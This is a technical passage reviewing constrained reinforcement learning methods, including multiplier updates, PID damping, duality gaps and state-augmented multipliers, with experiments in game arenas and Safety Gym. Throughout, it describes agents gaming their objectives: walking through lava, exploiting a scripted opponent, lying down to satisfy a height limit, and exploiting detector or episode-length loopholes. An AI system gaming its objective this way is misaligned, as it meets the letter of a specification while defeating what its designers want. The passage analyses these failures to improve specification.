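Dividing C by Z therefore gives a weighted average of the probabilities, which always lies between 0 and 1. It is the probability that the character is doing what the constraint limits at a randomly chosen step, with earlier steps more likely to be chosen. The constraint C(π) ≤ d becomes C(π)/Z ≤ d/Z, and the designer can set the right-hand side directly, for example to 0.01 for lava. With γ = 0.9 and a long episode, Z is about 10, so the same limit on the original scale would be a total discounted cost of 0.1, which few designers would have chosen by intuition.

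The weighted average equals the share of time only if all steps count equally, and discounting can make the two very different. At γ = 0.9, the value in the arena experiments, a character could avoid lava for 44 steps, stand in it for the rest of a long episode, and still meet a 1% limit, because its discounted share would be 0.9⁴⁴, or 0.97%. Roy and colleagues avoid this problem by updating the multipliers from a plain average over recent steps. They keep the discount in the networks that predict future costs because it makes training numerically stable.

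The derivation also treats Z as a constant, but an arena episode ends when the character reaches the goal, so the character influences how many steps the average covers. Two steps in lava are 2% of a 100-step journey but only 1% of a 200-step one, so a character could meet a 1% limit by lingering on safe ground. Training gives it little reason to do so, since waiting delays the reward for reaching the goal and doesn't cancel the penalty for the lava. Still, the limit caps only the share of steps spent in lava, so a longer episode can include more of them.

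The designer can also require a behaviour instead of forbidding it by replacing the indicator I with 1 − I, so that the cost falls on steps where the behaviour is absent. Changing the sign of the cost would instead turn a penalty into a bonus. A character that earns a bonus at every step may put off reaching the goal to collect more, much like the boat that circled for points.

### Impossible limits

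If no policy can meet a limit, the ordinary update keeps raising the multiplier indefinitely. Roy and colleagues deliberately created this situation by requiring a character never to touch the ground. They kept this requirement for 7.5 million steps, then replaced it with a feasible one for 2.5 million more. The arena updates the multiplier once every 2,000 steps, so it could rise 3,750 times in a row during the impossible phase.

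As the multiplier grew, each update changed the policy more. This also disrupted the critics, the networks that predict future rewards and costs. Their training targets depend on the actions that the current policy would take next, so large changes to the policy also change the targets sharply. The critics' errors diverged and the character's performance collapsed. A requirement that can be met but takes a long time to learn can cause the same problem, because its multiplier keeps rising until the agent learns to meet it.

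The remedy was to pass the multipliers through a softmax, a function that turns any set of numbers into positive weights with a sum of 1:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Training adjusts zₖ rather than λₖ. An extra value, a₀, reserves some weight for the main reward. That weight, λ₀, is 1 minus the total weight of the K constraints. With one constraint and a₀ = 0, setting z to 5 gives the constraint a weight of 0.993 and the reward 0.007, a ratio of about 148 to 1. At z = 10 the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, but the two weights still add up to 1. A constraint can therefore outweigh the reward by any factor without making the policy updates arbitrarily large. In the impossible-limit test, the normalised multiplier and the critics' errors stayed bounded.

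With a single constraint, the softmax is equivalent to the division by 1 + λ that Stooke and colleagues used, with λ = exp(z − a₀). It also handles several constraints, which share a fixed total weight. Because a softmax weight is always positive, the agent still has some incentive to reduce a cost that is already low enough, whereas an ordinary multiplier can fall to zero once the agent comfortably meets the limit.

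A hard cap on the multiplier is simpler. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* sets each task's cap at the highest fixed multiplier that the task tolerated in its sweep. On the training tasks, the average multiplier peaked between 25% and 46% of the cap and then declined slowly, so the cap did not limit it on average. However, a cap that is too low would leave a feasible limit unenforced.

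The softmax keeps training stable under an impossible limit, but as z rises, the weight on the main reward approaches zero and the character neglects its task to pursue the limit. A designer could look for a z that never levels off as a sign of an impossible limit, although early in training a difficult but achievable limit would look the same.

### A success constraint

The main reward can lose its influence even when all the limits are feasible. An untrained character is likely to exceed several limits at once, and those limits together take nearly all the weight. Roy and colleagues responded by making success a constraint as well. In the arena, the character had to reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes. While it fell short, the multiplier for that constraint rose, and the main reward used this multiplier whenever it was larger than λ₀. They called this a *bootstrap constraint*.

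For example, suppose a₀ is 0 and the character is failing five limits and the success requirement, each with z = 3. Each of the six constraints then has a weight of 16.5%, which leaves 0.8% for the main reward. If the reward uses the success multiplier instead, its weight rises twentyfold, to 16.5%. Once the character reaches its goal often enough, the success multiplier falls and the reward returns to its own weight.

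A success constraint could be used without applying its multiplier to the main reward, but its signal would be sparse, giving a character that has never reached the goal no indication of which way to go. The main reward includes a small amount for each step of progress toward the goal, so giving it more weight helps the character from the beginning.

### Arena and OpenWorld

The arena character had five continuous controls. Two set its velocity, one set its turning rate, and the other two made it jump or recharge its energy when their values rose above zero. Its 53 inputs included its position, the surrounding lava, its energy level, the time left, and how often it had shown each restricted behaviour so far in the episode. The team trained it with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions.

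Their second environment, OpenWorld, was about 30,000 times as large as the character. It had mountains, tunnels, buildings with several storeys, and 50 pads that threw the character into the air. Recharging there also meant standing still. The limits were similar in the two environments:

| Behaviour | Arena | OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Marker out of view | at most 10% | at most 10% |
| Off the ground | at most 40% | at most 40% |
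| In lava | at most 1% | at most 0.1% |
| Above the speed limit | at most 1% | no limit |
| Below minimum energy | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| Reaching the goal | at least 99% | at least 80% |

When Roy and colleagues imposed the arena limits one at a time, the character learned to reach the goal within each limit in 3 million steps. Avoiding lava slowed it down considerably more than avoiding jumps. They then compared four ways of training with all five requirements in view, using five runs of 10 million steps for each:

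| Training | Reaches the goal | Meets the five limits |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | yes, very quickly | no |
| Five limits | no | yes |
| Five limits and a success constraint | yes | yes |
| The same, with the borrowed multiplier | yes, much sooner | yes |

With only the five limits, the character settled on a trivial behaviour that satisfied them all, and it could hardly change that behaviour without breaking one. The other constrained runs show that much better policies were available within the same limits. The robot arm that held on to its brick was stuck in a similar way, but here the constraints themselves kept the character from reaching a better policy. The success constraint let the character learn policies that broke some limits and correct them later. Replacing soft actor-critic with another algorithm, TD3, also produced a character that performed well within all the limits.

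The tests measure compliance less precisely than the limits define it. Each point on the learning curves comes from ten test episodes in each of five runs. One failure in those 50 episodes would give a success rate of 98%, so a single point can't establish whether the true rate is above 99%.

In OpenWorld, the character learned to reach its goal within all four limits after up to 50 million steps. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, an online article about the project, attributes this to the same multiplier settings as in the arena, but the paper reports different settings. The multipliers had a learning rate of 0.03 in the arena, where they changed every 2,000 steps, and 0.00005 in OpenWorld, where they changed at every step. The more frequent changes in OpenWorld partly offset the lower learning rate, but the method still has settings that a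 developer must choose.

Even so, the practical case for constraints is strong. A search over 343 sets of weights found none that satisfied three requirements, while the constrained method satisfied five in runs of 10 million steps. In his doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) acknowledges that adjusting multipliers lengthens each training run but argues that designers more than recover the time because they redesign the reward less often.

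### Oscillating multipliers

A multiplier can also cause trouble when the limit is feasible. Stooke and colleagues traced the problem to the fact that the ordinary update accumulates past violations, which engineers call integral control. A simplified version of their analysis shows the effect. Let e be the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit. Suppose that the pursuit of reward pushes the cost up at a steady rate r, and that the multiplier pushes it down at a rate proportional to λ:

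de/dt = r − bλ and dλ/dt = Ke

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²e/dt² = −bKe

This is the equation of a frictionless spring, which oscillates forever. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks when the cost returns to the limit. The high multiplier keeps pushing the cost down, and the multiplier then falls until the cost climbs back to the limit, when it is too low to keep the cost from exceeding the limit again. In real training, the curvature of the reward and cost functions can add some friction, so the oscillations may die out.

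Stooke and colleagues proposed adding friction through the multiplier itself. If λ also includes a *proportional* term Pe, which responds to the current violation, the equation becomes

d²e/dt² = −bKe − bP(de/dt)

The new term opposes movement in either direction. They also added a *derivative* term, which responds to increases in the cost even before it exceeds the limit. The full rule is

λ = max(0, K_P(C − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, C − C_previous))

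where I is the running total of violations, which never falls below zero. Engineers call this combination PID control, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms, and use it widely in machinery.

Suppose the cost limit is 25, K_I = 0.01, K_P = K_D = 0.02, and the integral term is currently 0.5. If the average cost jumps from 20 to 40, the ordinary update raises the multiplier to 0.65. The PID rule adds another 0.3 for the violation and 0.4 for the jump, so its multiplier rises to 1.35 and penalizes the violation more heavily. If the cost then drops back to 20, the PID multiplier falls faster, to 0.50, while the ordinary multiplier is still 0.60.

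The team tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots seek goals among hazards. In most of the environments, the ordinary update produced oscillations or recovered slowly from overshooting. In a task for a four-legged robot with 12 joints, a proportional term removed the oscillations at cost limits from 50 to 200 and kept returns good. Making the ordinary update faster also reduced the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot's final return was lower. A derivative term prevented the initial overshoot.

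The correct multiplier depends on the scale of the reward, so Stooke and colleagues also rescaled the cost's contribution to each policy update to give reward and cost equal influence at λ = 1. With this change, multiplying all rewards by 0.1 or 10 barely changed the course of learning.

Later work has added other forms of damping. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* estimates the unknown influences on the cost and compensates for them. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of this method, which was tested only in simulation. Adding a penalty for squared violations to the Lagrangian, a technique from the 1960s, also produces damping. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* uses this augmented Lagrangian to stabilise multipliers that a neural network learns.

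### Automatic updates against the best fixed weight

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested how well automatic updates perform on four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. The tasks used a simple robot that can turn and move forward or back. For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers and found the one at which the cost met a limit of 25. They then trained agents with the ordinary automatic update under the same limit, averaging the results over ten runs.

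The best fixed multiplier differed between tasks, and larger values reduced the return. The automatic update matched the best fixed multiplier on the Circle and Goal tasks and achieved higher returns on the harder Button and Push tasks. In theory, both methods should reach the same optimum, so the advantage probably comes from how training proceeds. The agent was cautious from the start with a fixed multiplier, whereas with an automatic one it pursued reward first and then reduced its cost. Learning on Push had not fully converged when training ended, so part of the advantage there may be faster learning.

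A further comparison, with six runs per method, tested the ordinary update against a version with a proportional term but no derivative term. The violation columns give the share of training steps over the limit after the agent first met it:

| Task | Ordinary: best return | Ordinary: violations | Proportional term: best return | Proportional term: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
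| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | never met the limit | never met the limit |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

The proportional term made the multiplier smoother on every task but didn't reliably improve compliance or return. Spoor and colleagues reasonably conclude that PID control needs careful tuning, although they tested only one configuration. Both of its coefficients were 0.0001, compared with a step size of 0.035 for the ordinary update and a proportional coefficient of 0.25 or 1 in most of the experiments by Stooke and colleagues. A multiplier that moved too slowly may explain the failure on Goal and some of the smoothness.

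The violation rates also matter when a team chooses which version of an agent to release. Under the ordinary update, an agent taken from a random point after it first met the limit would have exceeded it between a fifth and almost half of the time. Spoor and colleagues suggest keeping the version that performed best during training. This is sensible if the team then measures that version's cost again on new episodes, because choosing the highest return among versions that appeared to comply favours those whose cost was underestimated by chance.

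### Compliance and gaming

None of these experiments measured specification gaming separately. Roy and colleagues recorded the return and how often each restricted behaviour occurred. The studies of multiplier updates recorded return and cost. In the arena, the team reported the same rate that the constraint limited, so a good result shows that the character complied with the requirement as written. Nobody rated whether its movements looked more natural to a player.

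The arena reward also left little to exploit. A character receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, so it can't collect the reward repeatedly. The unconstrained character did game its objective in the broad sense, because it scored well while walking through lava that the designers wanted it to avoid. But the designers already knew about all five requirements and had a detector for each. The experiment supports using constraints for requirements that a designer can list in advance, but it doesn't show how constraints affect exploits that nobody has foreseen.

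Ubisoft describes behaviour closer to that harder case. One character reached its goals but jumped needlessly and kept swinging its view from side to side. Limiting time off the ground is a natural way to address the jumping, and the article gives 10% as an example. Both experiments set the limit at 40%, which still allows a lot of jumping. Neither environment had an indicator for the swinging view, though keeping the marker in sight may have restricted it indirectly.

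Another agent, trained to play the fighting game *For Honor*, learned to exploit a weakness in its opponent's scripted behaviour by running away and ambushing it. Ubisoft reports no attempt to retrain the agent with a constraint. Designing one would be difficult, because retreating is sometimes good play. A strict limit on running away would also forbid legitimate retreats, and a loose one might still allow the exploit. Fixing the scripted opponent could be easier than designing a constraint.

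Roy nevertheless argues that the framework makes exploitative behaviour less likely because designers must specify what they want more thoroughly. This is plausible, but the experiments did not compare designers working with and without constraints. He also points to the benefits of aiming for a satisfactory level instead of maximising without end, but this applies only to the constrained behaviours. The agent still maximises the main reward, so it can exploit a loophole there unless a constraint happens to block it. Roy acknowledges that some aspects of behaviour may not fit conveniently into an indicator.

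## A task that no weighted sum of rewards can produce

None of the 343 combinations of penalties that Roy and colleagues tried met their three requirements, but a combination between the values on their grid might have worked. For some tasks, however, no fixed set of weights works. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of such a task and a method that performs it by changing the weights while the agent works.

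### A hub and two sites

The agent moves between a hub and two sites it must monitor. From the hub it must go to one of the sites at the next step. From a site it can stay or return to the hub. It earns a reward of 1 for every step at the hub, and it must spend at least a third of its time at each site. The reward and the share of time at each site are long-run averages without discounting.

The requirements leave the agent at most a third of its time for the hub. An agent that chooses between its two options with equal probability at every step spends exactly a third of its time in each place. It therefore reaches this limit, and no permitted policy does better.

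Suppose the designer replaces the requirements with weights. A step at the hub still earns 1, while a step at site 1 earns λ₁ and a step at site 2 earns λ₂.

| Weights | Behaviour that maximises the sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Half the time at the hub | The sites need two thirds of the time and get half |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Always at site 1 | No time at site 2 |
| λ₁ = 1, λ₂ below 1 | Any mixture of the hub and site 1 | No time at site 2 |
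| Equal and above 1 | No time at the hub | No reward |
| Both exactly 1 | Any behaviour at all | Anything |

The second and third rows also apply with the sites swapped. The published proof leaves out the ties in the third and fourth rows, but those weights fail too. When both weights are 1, every place gives the same reward. The coin-tossing policy is then optimal, but so is staying at site 1 forever, and the reward doesn't favor either one.

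### The right value and the wrong policy

If V₀, V₁ and V₂ are the shares of time at the hub and the two sites, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = V₀ + λ₁(V₁ − 1/3) + λ₂(V₂ − 1/3)

Because these are minimum requirements, each multiplier acts as a bonus and rises while the agent falls short. Two numbers summarise the problem:

P\* = max over π of min over λ of L, and D\* = min over λ of max over π of L

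P\* is the return of the best policy that meets the requirements. The dual value, D\*, is never lower than P\*, because in the dual problem the policy can respond to the multipliers. The difference D\* − P\* is the *duality gap*. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and some policy meets every requirement by some margin.

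Their proof uses occupancy measures. Any mixture of two policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, whose return is the same mixture of their returns. A graph of the best return against the required amount of a constrained quantity is therefore concave. Each choice of multipliers corresponds to a straight line of a particular slope, and concavity ensures that some line touches the graph from above at any requirement. But a line can touch the graph along a whole straight segment. The best permitted policy may be in the middle of that segment, while an algorithm that maximises L may return a policy at one end.

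In the hub example with equal weights λ, the highest achievable L is 1/2 − λ/6 up to λ = 1 and λ/3 above that. Its minimum, at λ = 1, is 1/3, which equals P\*, so the gap is zero. But at λ = 1 every policy has L = 1/3, including the parked one, just as the two gaits tied at their best multiplier.

Paternain and colleagues wrote in 2019 that solving the dual problem gives the solution of the constrained problem. In 2021 the same four researchers proved a weaker result, that the policies maximising L at the best multipliers always include the best permitted policies but may also include others.

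In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) had already explained why this is common. For any fixed weights, some deterministic policy is optimal, but a constrained problem may require a random one. He compares this with rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy breaks even against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play is safe against one who can adapt. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) extended the result to a broader family of goals that no fixed reward can express.

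*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the duality gap goes from zero to positive when the constraint has to hold under a range of possible dynamics.

### A walker that lies down

The problem also appears in continuous control. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated two-legged walker to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. With ordinary multiplier updates, the walker usually ended training either walking normally above the limit or lying on the ground. The learning curves looked stable when averaged over several runs, but a single run alternated between these extremes. An arm that had to move fast while keeping its tip in a target area either stopped inside the area or swung in circles without keeping its tip there.

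A walker lying on the ground satisfies the limit without doing any of the task, which is close to gaming. Moskovitz and colleagues observed this behaviour but treated it as a failure of training to converge, and did not report how often it occurred.

They also trained agents with a fixed multiplier, the average of the values that ordinary agents reached by the end of training. On all five tasks, these agents scored lower than those trained with the team's method. This result agrees with the theory, but the average may not have been the best multiplier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the problem of ties.

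ReLOAD updates both the policy and the multiplier using twice the current gradient minus the previous one, so that each update accounts for the other's expected next change. This makes a circling path spiral inward. The walker learned a kneeling gait that made progress under the limit. The convergence proof covers a simplified version of the problem, not neural networks.

Rewarding randomness also breaks the tie. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, add a bonus for *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable the policy's actions are. In the hub example with both weights at 1, every policy earns the same reward, so the bonus favors the most unpredictable one, the coin toss. The counterexample therefore applies only to weighted sums of the task's rewards, whereas many algorithms, including the soft actor-critic that Roy and colleagues used, add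 an entropy bonus. A smaller bonus distorts the task less but requires more exact weights. Lu and colleagues prove that their method converges to a single policy, but only for small problems or policies with a simple mathematical form.

### Multipliers as memory

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that the policy will keep switching and make use of it. During training, the agent receives the multipliers as extra inputs alongside the state. An ordinary learning algorithm trains it on many combinations of the two, so that it learns the best behaviour for each set of weights. After training, the network stays fixed but the multipliers continue to change. After every round of T₀ steps, each one follows the rule

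λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η(cᵢ − share of the round spent at site i))

where cᵢ is the required share and η is a step size. As long as the multiplier stays above zero, it is η times the accumulated shortfall at that site. The floor at zero limits how much credit the agent can build up by staying too long.

Suppose an agent must spend at least 40% of its time at each of A and B but earns reward only at C, at 1 per step. For simplicity, let travel take no time and let η = 1. The agent spends each round at the site with the highest weight, breaking ties in the order C, A, B. The multipliers for A and B each rise by 0.4 after a round the agent spends elsewhere and fall by 0.6 after a round it spends at that site.

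| Round | λ for A | λ for B | Agent's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | C |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | C |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | C |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | A |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.6 | B |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | C |
| 7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | A |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | B |
| 9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | A |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.6 | B |

At the start of round 11 both multipliers are 1.0 again, so rounds 6 to 10 repeat indefinitely. In each cycle the agent spends two rounds at A, two at B and one at C, which is the best it can do within the requirements. Because of its slow start, its overall share of time at A is 30% after 10 rounds and 38% after 50, and approaches 40% without reaching it. Starting both multipliers at 1 would avoid this shortfall, but the designer would need to know that value in advance.

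### The guarantee and the experiments

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent meets every requirement in the long run with probability 1, and that its average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the best possible. Here B limits how far one step's reading can be from the requirement. The paper defines B for one requirement at a time, but the proof needs it to cover all of them together. At A, the readings differ from the requirements by 0.6 and 0.4, so B² is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. With η = 1, the loss is at most 0.26, which is more than the best possible reward of 0.2, so the bound is not useful. With η = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.026, but the agent then spends about 25 rounds at C before it first visits A or B.

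The guarantee assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement and that the agent has learned the best behaviour for any multipliers that arise. *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (2026) notes that the 2021 method does not specify how to choose the multipliers for training, so a designer has to guess which values the agent will encounter later. The proof also assumes that each round gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run shares. A second version of the theorem drops this assumption but requires sufficiently long rounds and a further condition on the dual function.

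The team first tested the method on the hub example for 1,000 rounds of ten steps each. The agent spent an average of a third of its time at site 1, although its policy there kept switching between always staying and always leaving. An ordinary primal-dual method, which learns the policy and multipliers together, produced the same pattern much more slowly. In one instance, λ₁ passed 1 at about round 382,000, but the policy didn't change until about round 390,000 because the agent had to relearn what to do.

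The second experiment used continuous states and actions. A point moved around a square and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. But no main reward competed with the requirements, which added up to only half its time. The multipliers also changed after every step, which is too short a round for an unbiased estimate. The result is encouraging but falls outside the conditions of the main theorem, and the team did not compare the method with any other on this task.

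Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues (2024) later applied the idea to groups of agents in *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning*. The agents share multipliers over a network and take turns at monitoring tasks as the multipliers oscillate.

### Randomness, memory and gaming

An agent that maximises a weighted sum of rewards by parking at one site games its objective in the broad sense, because it earns the highest possible score while leaving the other site unwatched. Changing the weights only changes which site it neglects. None of these experiments tested specifically for gaming, but in this task the failure follows mathematically from using a weighted sum.

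The agent needs either randomness or memory for this task. Szepesvári's post gives the standard proof that policies without memory, such as the coin toss, are enough for any constrained problem of this type if they may randomise. Without randomness, the agent needs memory, for example to repeat the cycle hub, site 1, site 1, hub, site 2, site 2. Both policies spend a third of the time in each place, but the cycle would suit a security guard better because it never leaves site 1 unvisited for more than four steps. A coin-tossing agent at the hub has about a 9% chance of missing site 1 for the next ten steps.

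Randomising is also harder with continuous actions. Paternain and colleagues point out that policy networks usually output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. A robot midway between two sites that picks its direction from a single bell curve can't go left half the time and right the other half without often heading somewhere in between. Multipliers that track past shortfalls let the robot commit to one site and then the other.

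Memory alone would not help under fixed weights. Roy and colleagues' arena character could see how often it had shown each restricted behaviour, but a fixed weighted sum gives the same reward for visiting a site whether the site has been empty for a minute or a day. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method, the history changes what the agent pursues. Tracking the worst cost so far in an episode also adds information about the past to the state.

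### Wrong detectors and wrong shares

The multipliers respond only to what the detectors record. Suppose the detector for site B also registers the agent when it is at C. The best policy according to the detector readings then spends 40% of the time at A and 60% at C, and it never visits B. The detector still records 60% for B, well above the requirement, so the multiplier for B falls to zero. The method would reliably find this loophole because this policy is the correct solution to the problem as written.

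If the designer sets the thresholds too high, for example at 60% for each of A and B, no policy can meet them. With η = 1 and both multipliers starting at zero, the agent spends two rounds at C, then alternates between A and B indefinitely. From then on, the sum of the two multipliers grows by 0.2 every round, so they eventually leave the range on which the agent trained. If the designer sets the thresholds too low, for example at 20% when the task needs 40%, the agent spends 60% of its time at C, and the designer cannot detect the mistake from the multipliers.

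An agent that spends the correct share of its time at each site may still not do what the designer wants. The guarantee applies to an endless run, so the agent could neglect a site for its first thousand steps and still comply. And if the reward at C has a loophole, the requirements still allow the agent to spend up to a fifth of its time exploiting it.

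## Limits on every step instead of on the total

Limits on long-run shares and on total cost do not restrict when violations happen. For a robot near people or fragile objects, the timing and severity of a violation can matter more than the total. Several teams have therefore tried to make limits hold at every step.

### Safety Gym and its cost limit

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 as a common set of tests for constrained reinforcement learning. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, who built it, describe its three simulated robots in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Point turns and drives on a flat plane, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with three motors in each. The robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of targets. Its surroundings can include hazards (circles on the ground that it can enter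 but shouldn't), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes randomly at the start of every episode, so the robot can't memorise a route.

The cost is 1 at every step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the team set the limit at 25, so a robot may act unsafely in 2.5% of steps on average.

The team tested two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with and without a learned multiplier. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017. CPO calculates a new penalty weight at each update instead of carrying a multiplier over from the last one. It considers only policies close to the current one, predicts their returns and costs from recent data, and chooses the best policy that it predicts will stay within the limit. In theory, this keeps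 the agent within the limit throughout training.

The results below are averages over 18 environments with three runs in each. Both columns are relative to PPO without constraints.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Learned multipliers removed nearly all of the excess cost, while CPO removed only about two fifths of it. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO's predictions and note that their result contradicts the 2017 paper by Achiam and colleagues. They left out a learned failure predictor that the original version used, and they tuned every algorithm by hand, so CPO may be able to do better.

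Complying with the limits reduced the return of the two algorithms with multipliers by about 70% or more. With the Doggo robot they earned almost no return, although it learned to walk well without constraints. A robot that hardly walks also meets few hazards, so Doggo's low cost is weak evidence that it learned to avoid them.

The experiments did not measure gaming. The easier version of the goal task contains a vase that the robot can hit without adding to its cost, so counting those collisions would have shown whether a limit on hazards makes a robot more careful in general or just diverts it into whatever the cost function omits. Ray and colleagues reported only the return and the specified costs.

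### Equal totals, different behaviour

As with the two gaits, clean episodes can offset bad ones, so a robot can meet the limit of 25 even if it spends one episode in 40 entirely inside a hazard. The 0-or-1 cost also doesn't distinguish crossing the edge of a hazard from driving through the middle. A cost that measured depth would only partly help, because one step at a depth of 20 cm would add as much to the total as 20 steps at 1 cm, and clean steps could offset either.

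Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure of how violations cluster during training. For each episode, they divide the length of the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost by the length of the episode. They take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average these values over all batches or only the worst ones. In their introductory example, two paths have similar total costs, but the longest run is 8 steps in one and 3 in the other.

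They tested five algorithms on a simple navigation task called Circle2D. The agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circle, but most of the circle is forbidden. Episodes last up to 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC both had an average cost per step of 0.11 over the whole of training. In the last third, however, the new measure was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, or about 10 and 25 consecutive steps in a 50-step episode. WCSAC had the longer runs even though it is meant to control the average cost of the worst half of episodes. The real difference may be larger, because CPO's batches contained ten episodes and WCSAC's only one, and taking the longest run out of ten episodes tends to raise the figure.

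The measure describes exploration and can mislead about the final policy. After training, CPO had an average cost of 8.28, well over the limit, while WCSAC's was 0.01. On three of the four levels, TRPO with a multiplier had the lowest values late in training because it ignored the constraint and walked straight through the forbidden region. The crossing took 9 of 50 steps, so its longest run of violations was only 18% of the episode. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading the measure alongside the total cost. If a designer constrained only this measure, an agent could comply by crossing the forbidden region quickly.

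A limit on total cost is also easier to meet in a shorter episode. In a task with a one-legged hopping robot, episodes can end early. TRPO with a multiplier had a lower total cost early in training than an algorithm called SAC-LB, but its episodes were also much shorter. Relative to length, the cost of its longest runs was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76 for SAC-LB. Eckel and colleagues warn that agents might learn to end episodes early to keep costs down. They did not test whether any agent learned to do this, and falling over also gives up future reward. The risk is the reverse of the one in the game arena, where a character could reduce the share of time it spent in lava by making the episode longer.

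### Motors that switch between extremes

A robot can avoid every hazard and still strain its own motors. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that switch rapidly between the most extreme actions available, which engineers call bang-bang control. In one task, the agent must swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it there. The best way to swing it up is to push with full force one way and then the other. Once the pole is up, small corrections keep it balanced, but so do full pushes to the left and right that alternate fast enough to cancel out. A reward for balance alone is the same in both cases, so training does not favor the small corrections. On a real machine, the alternating full pushes waste energy, shake the structure and wear out parts.

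Part of the switching occurs because the policy draws each action at random from a bell curve. If a wide curve doesn't disturb the pole, the reward doesn't push the policy to narrow it. Bohez and colleagues found that using the average action instead of a random draw made the motion somewhat smoother.

They reversed the usual constrained problem. Instead of maximising reward within a cost limit, the agent minimises the cost while keeping the reward above a floor:

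minimise C(π) subject to R(π) ≥ r̄

Here R is the average reward per step and r̄ is the floor. The Lagrangian is λ(R − r̄) − C, so the multiplier now weights the reward. The multiplier rises while R is below the floor and falls once R exceeds it. The agent therefore learns the task first and reduces C afterwards.

On three standard benchmarks, the team compared this method with the plain reward and with the benchmark's original reward, which includes a fixed bonus for gentle control. The constrained agents had a reward floor of 0.9 out of 1. Each cell gives the average reward and the average control force over the second half of the episode, after the initial swing or stand:

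| Task | Plain reward | Original reward with bonus | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 1.000 / 1.459 | 0.998 / 0.074 | 0.998 / 0.013 |
| Humanoid standing | 0.993 / 37.29 | 0.999 / 27.01 | 0.998 / 4.54 |
| Humanoid walking | 0.984 / 26.82 | 0.990 / 29.42 | 0.903 / 21.60 |

With the plain reward, the balancing agent used over a hundred times as much force as the constrained one for nearly the same reward. The constrained humanoid learned to stand with its legs closer together, which took 83% less force than under the original reward. In the walking task, it saved force by slowing down until its reward was just above the floor. The agent trained with the fixed bonus used slightly more force in that task than the agent with no bonus.

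This is among the clearer measurements of gaming in the broad sense, because the table records both the reward the agents pursued and a cost the designers cared about. But the cost measures the size of the forces, not how often they reverse, which is also part of the complaint about bang-bang control. To assess the reversals, the team relied on recordings of the control signal and on averaged video frames, in which a trembling humanoid looks blurred.

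The reversal also changes which flaws the agent has reason to exploit. Once the reward reaches its floor, the agent gains nothing from raising it further, so it has less reason to exploit a flaw that only matters at very high rewards. But it now has a strong incentive to exploit any flaw in how the cost measures effort.

### A multiplier for each state

A walking robot can keep its average speed above a required minimum by alternating dashes and pauses. To prevent this, Bohez and colleagues gave every state its own multiplier, λ(s). A continuous task has infinitely many states, so a neural network produces the multiplier for the robot's current state. This assumes that similar states need similar multipliers. The same network also predicts future reward and future cost.

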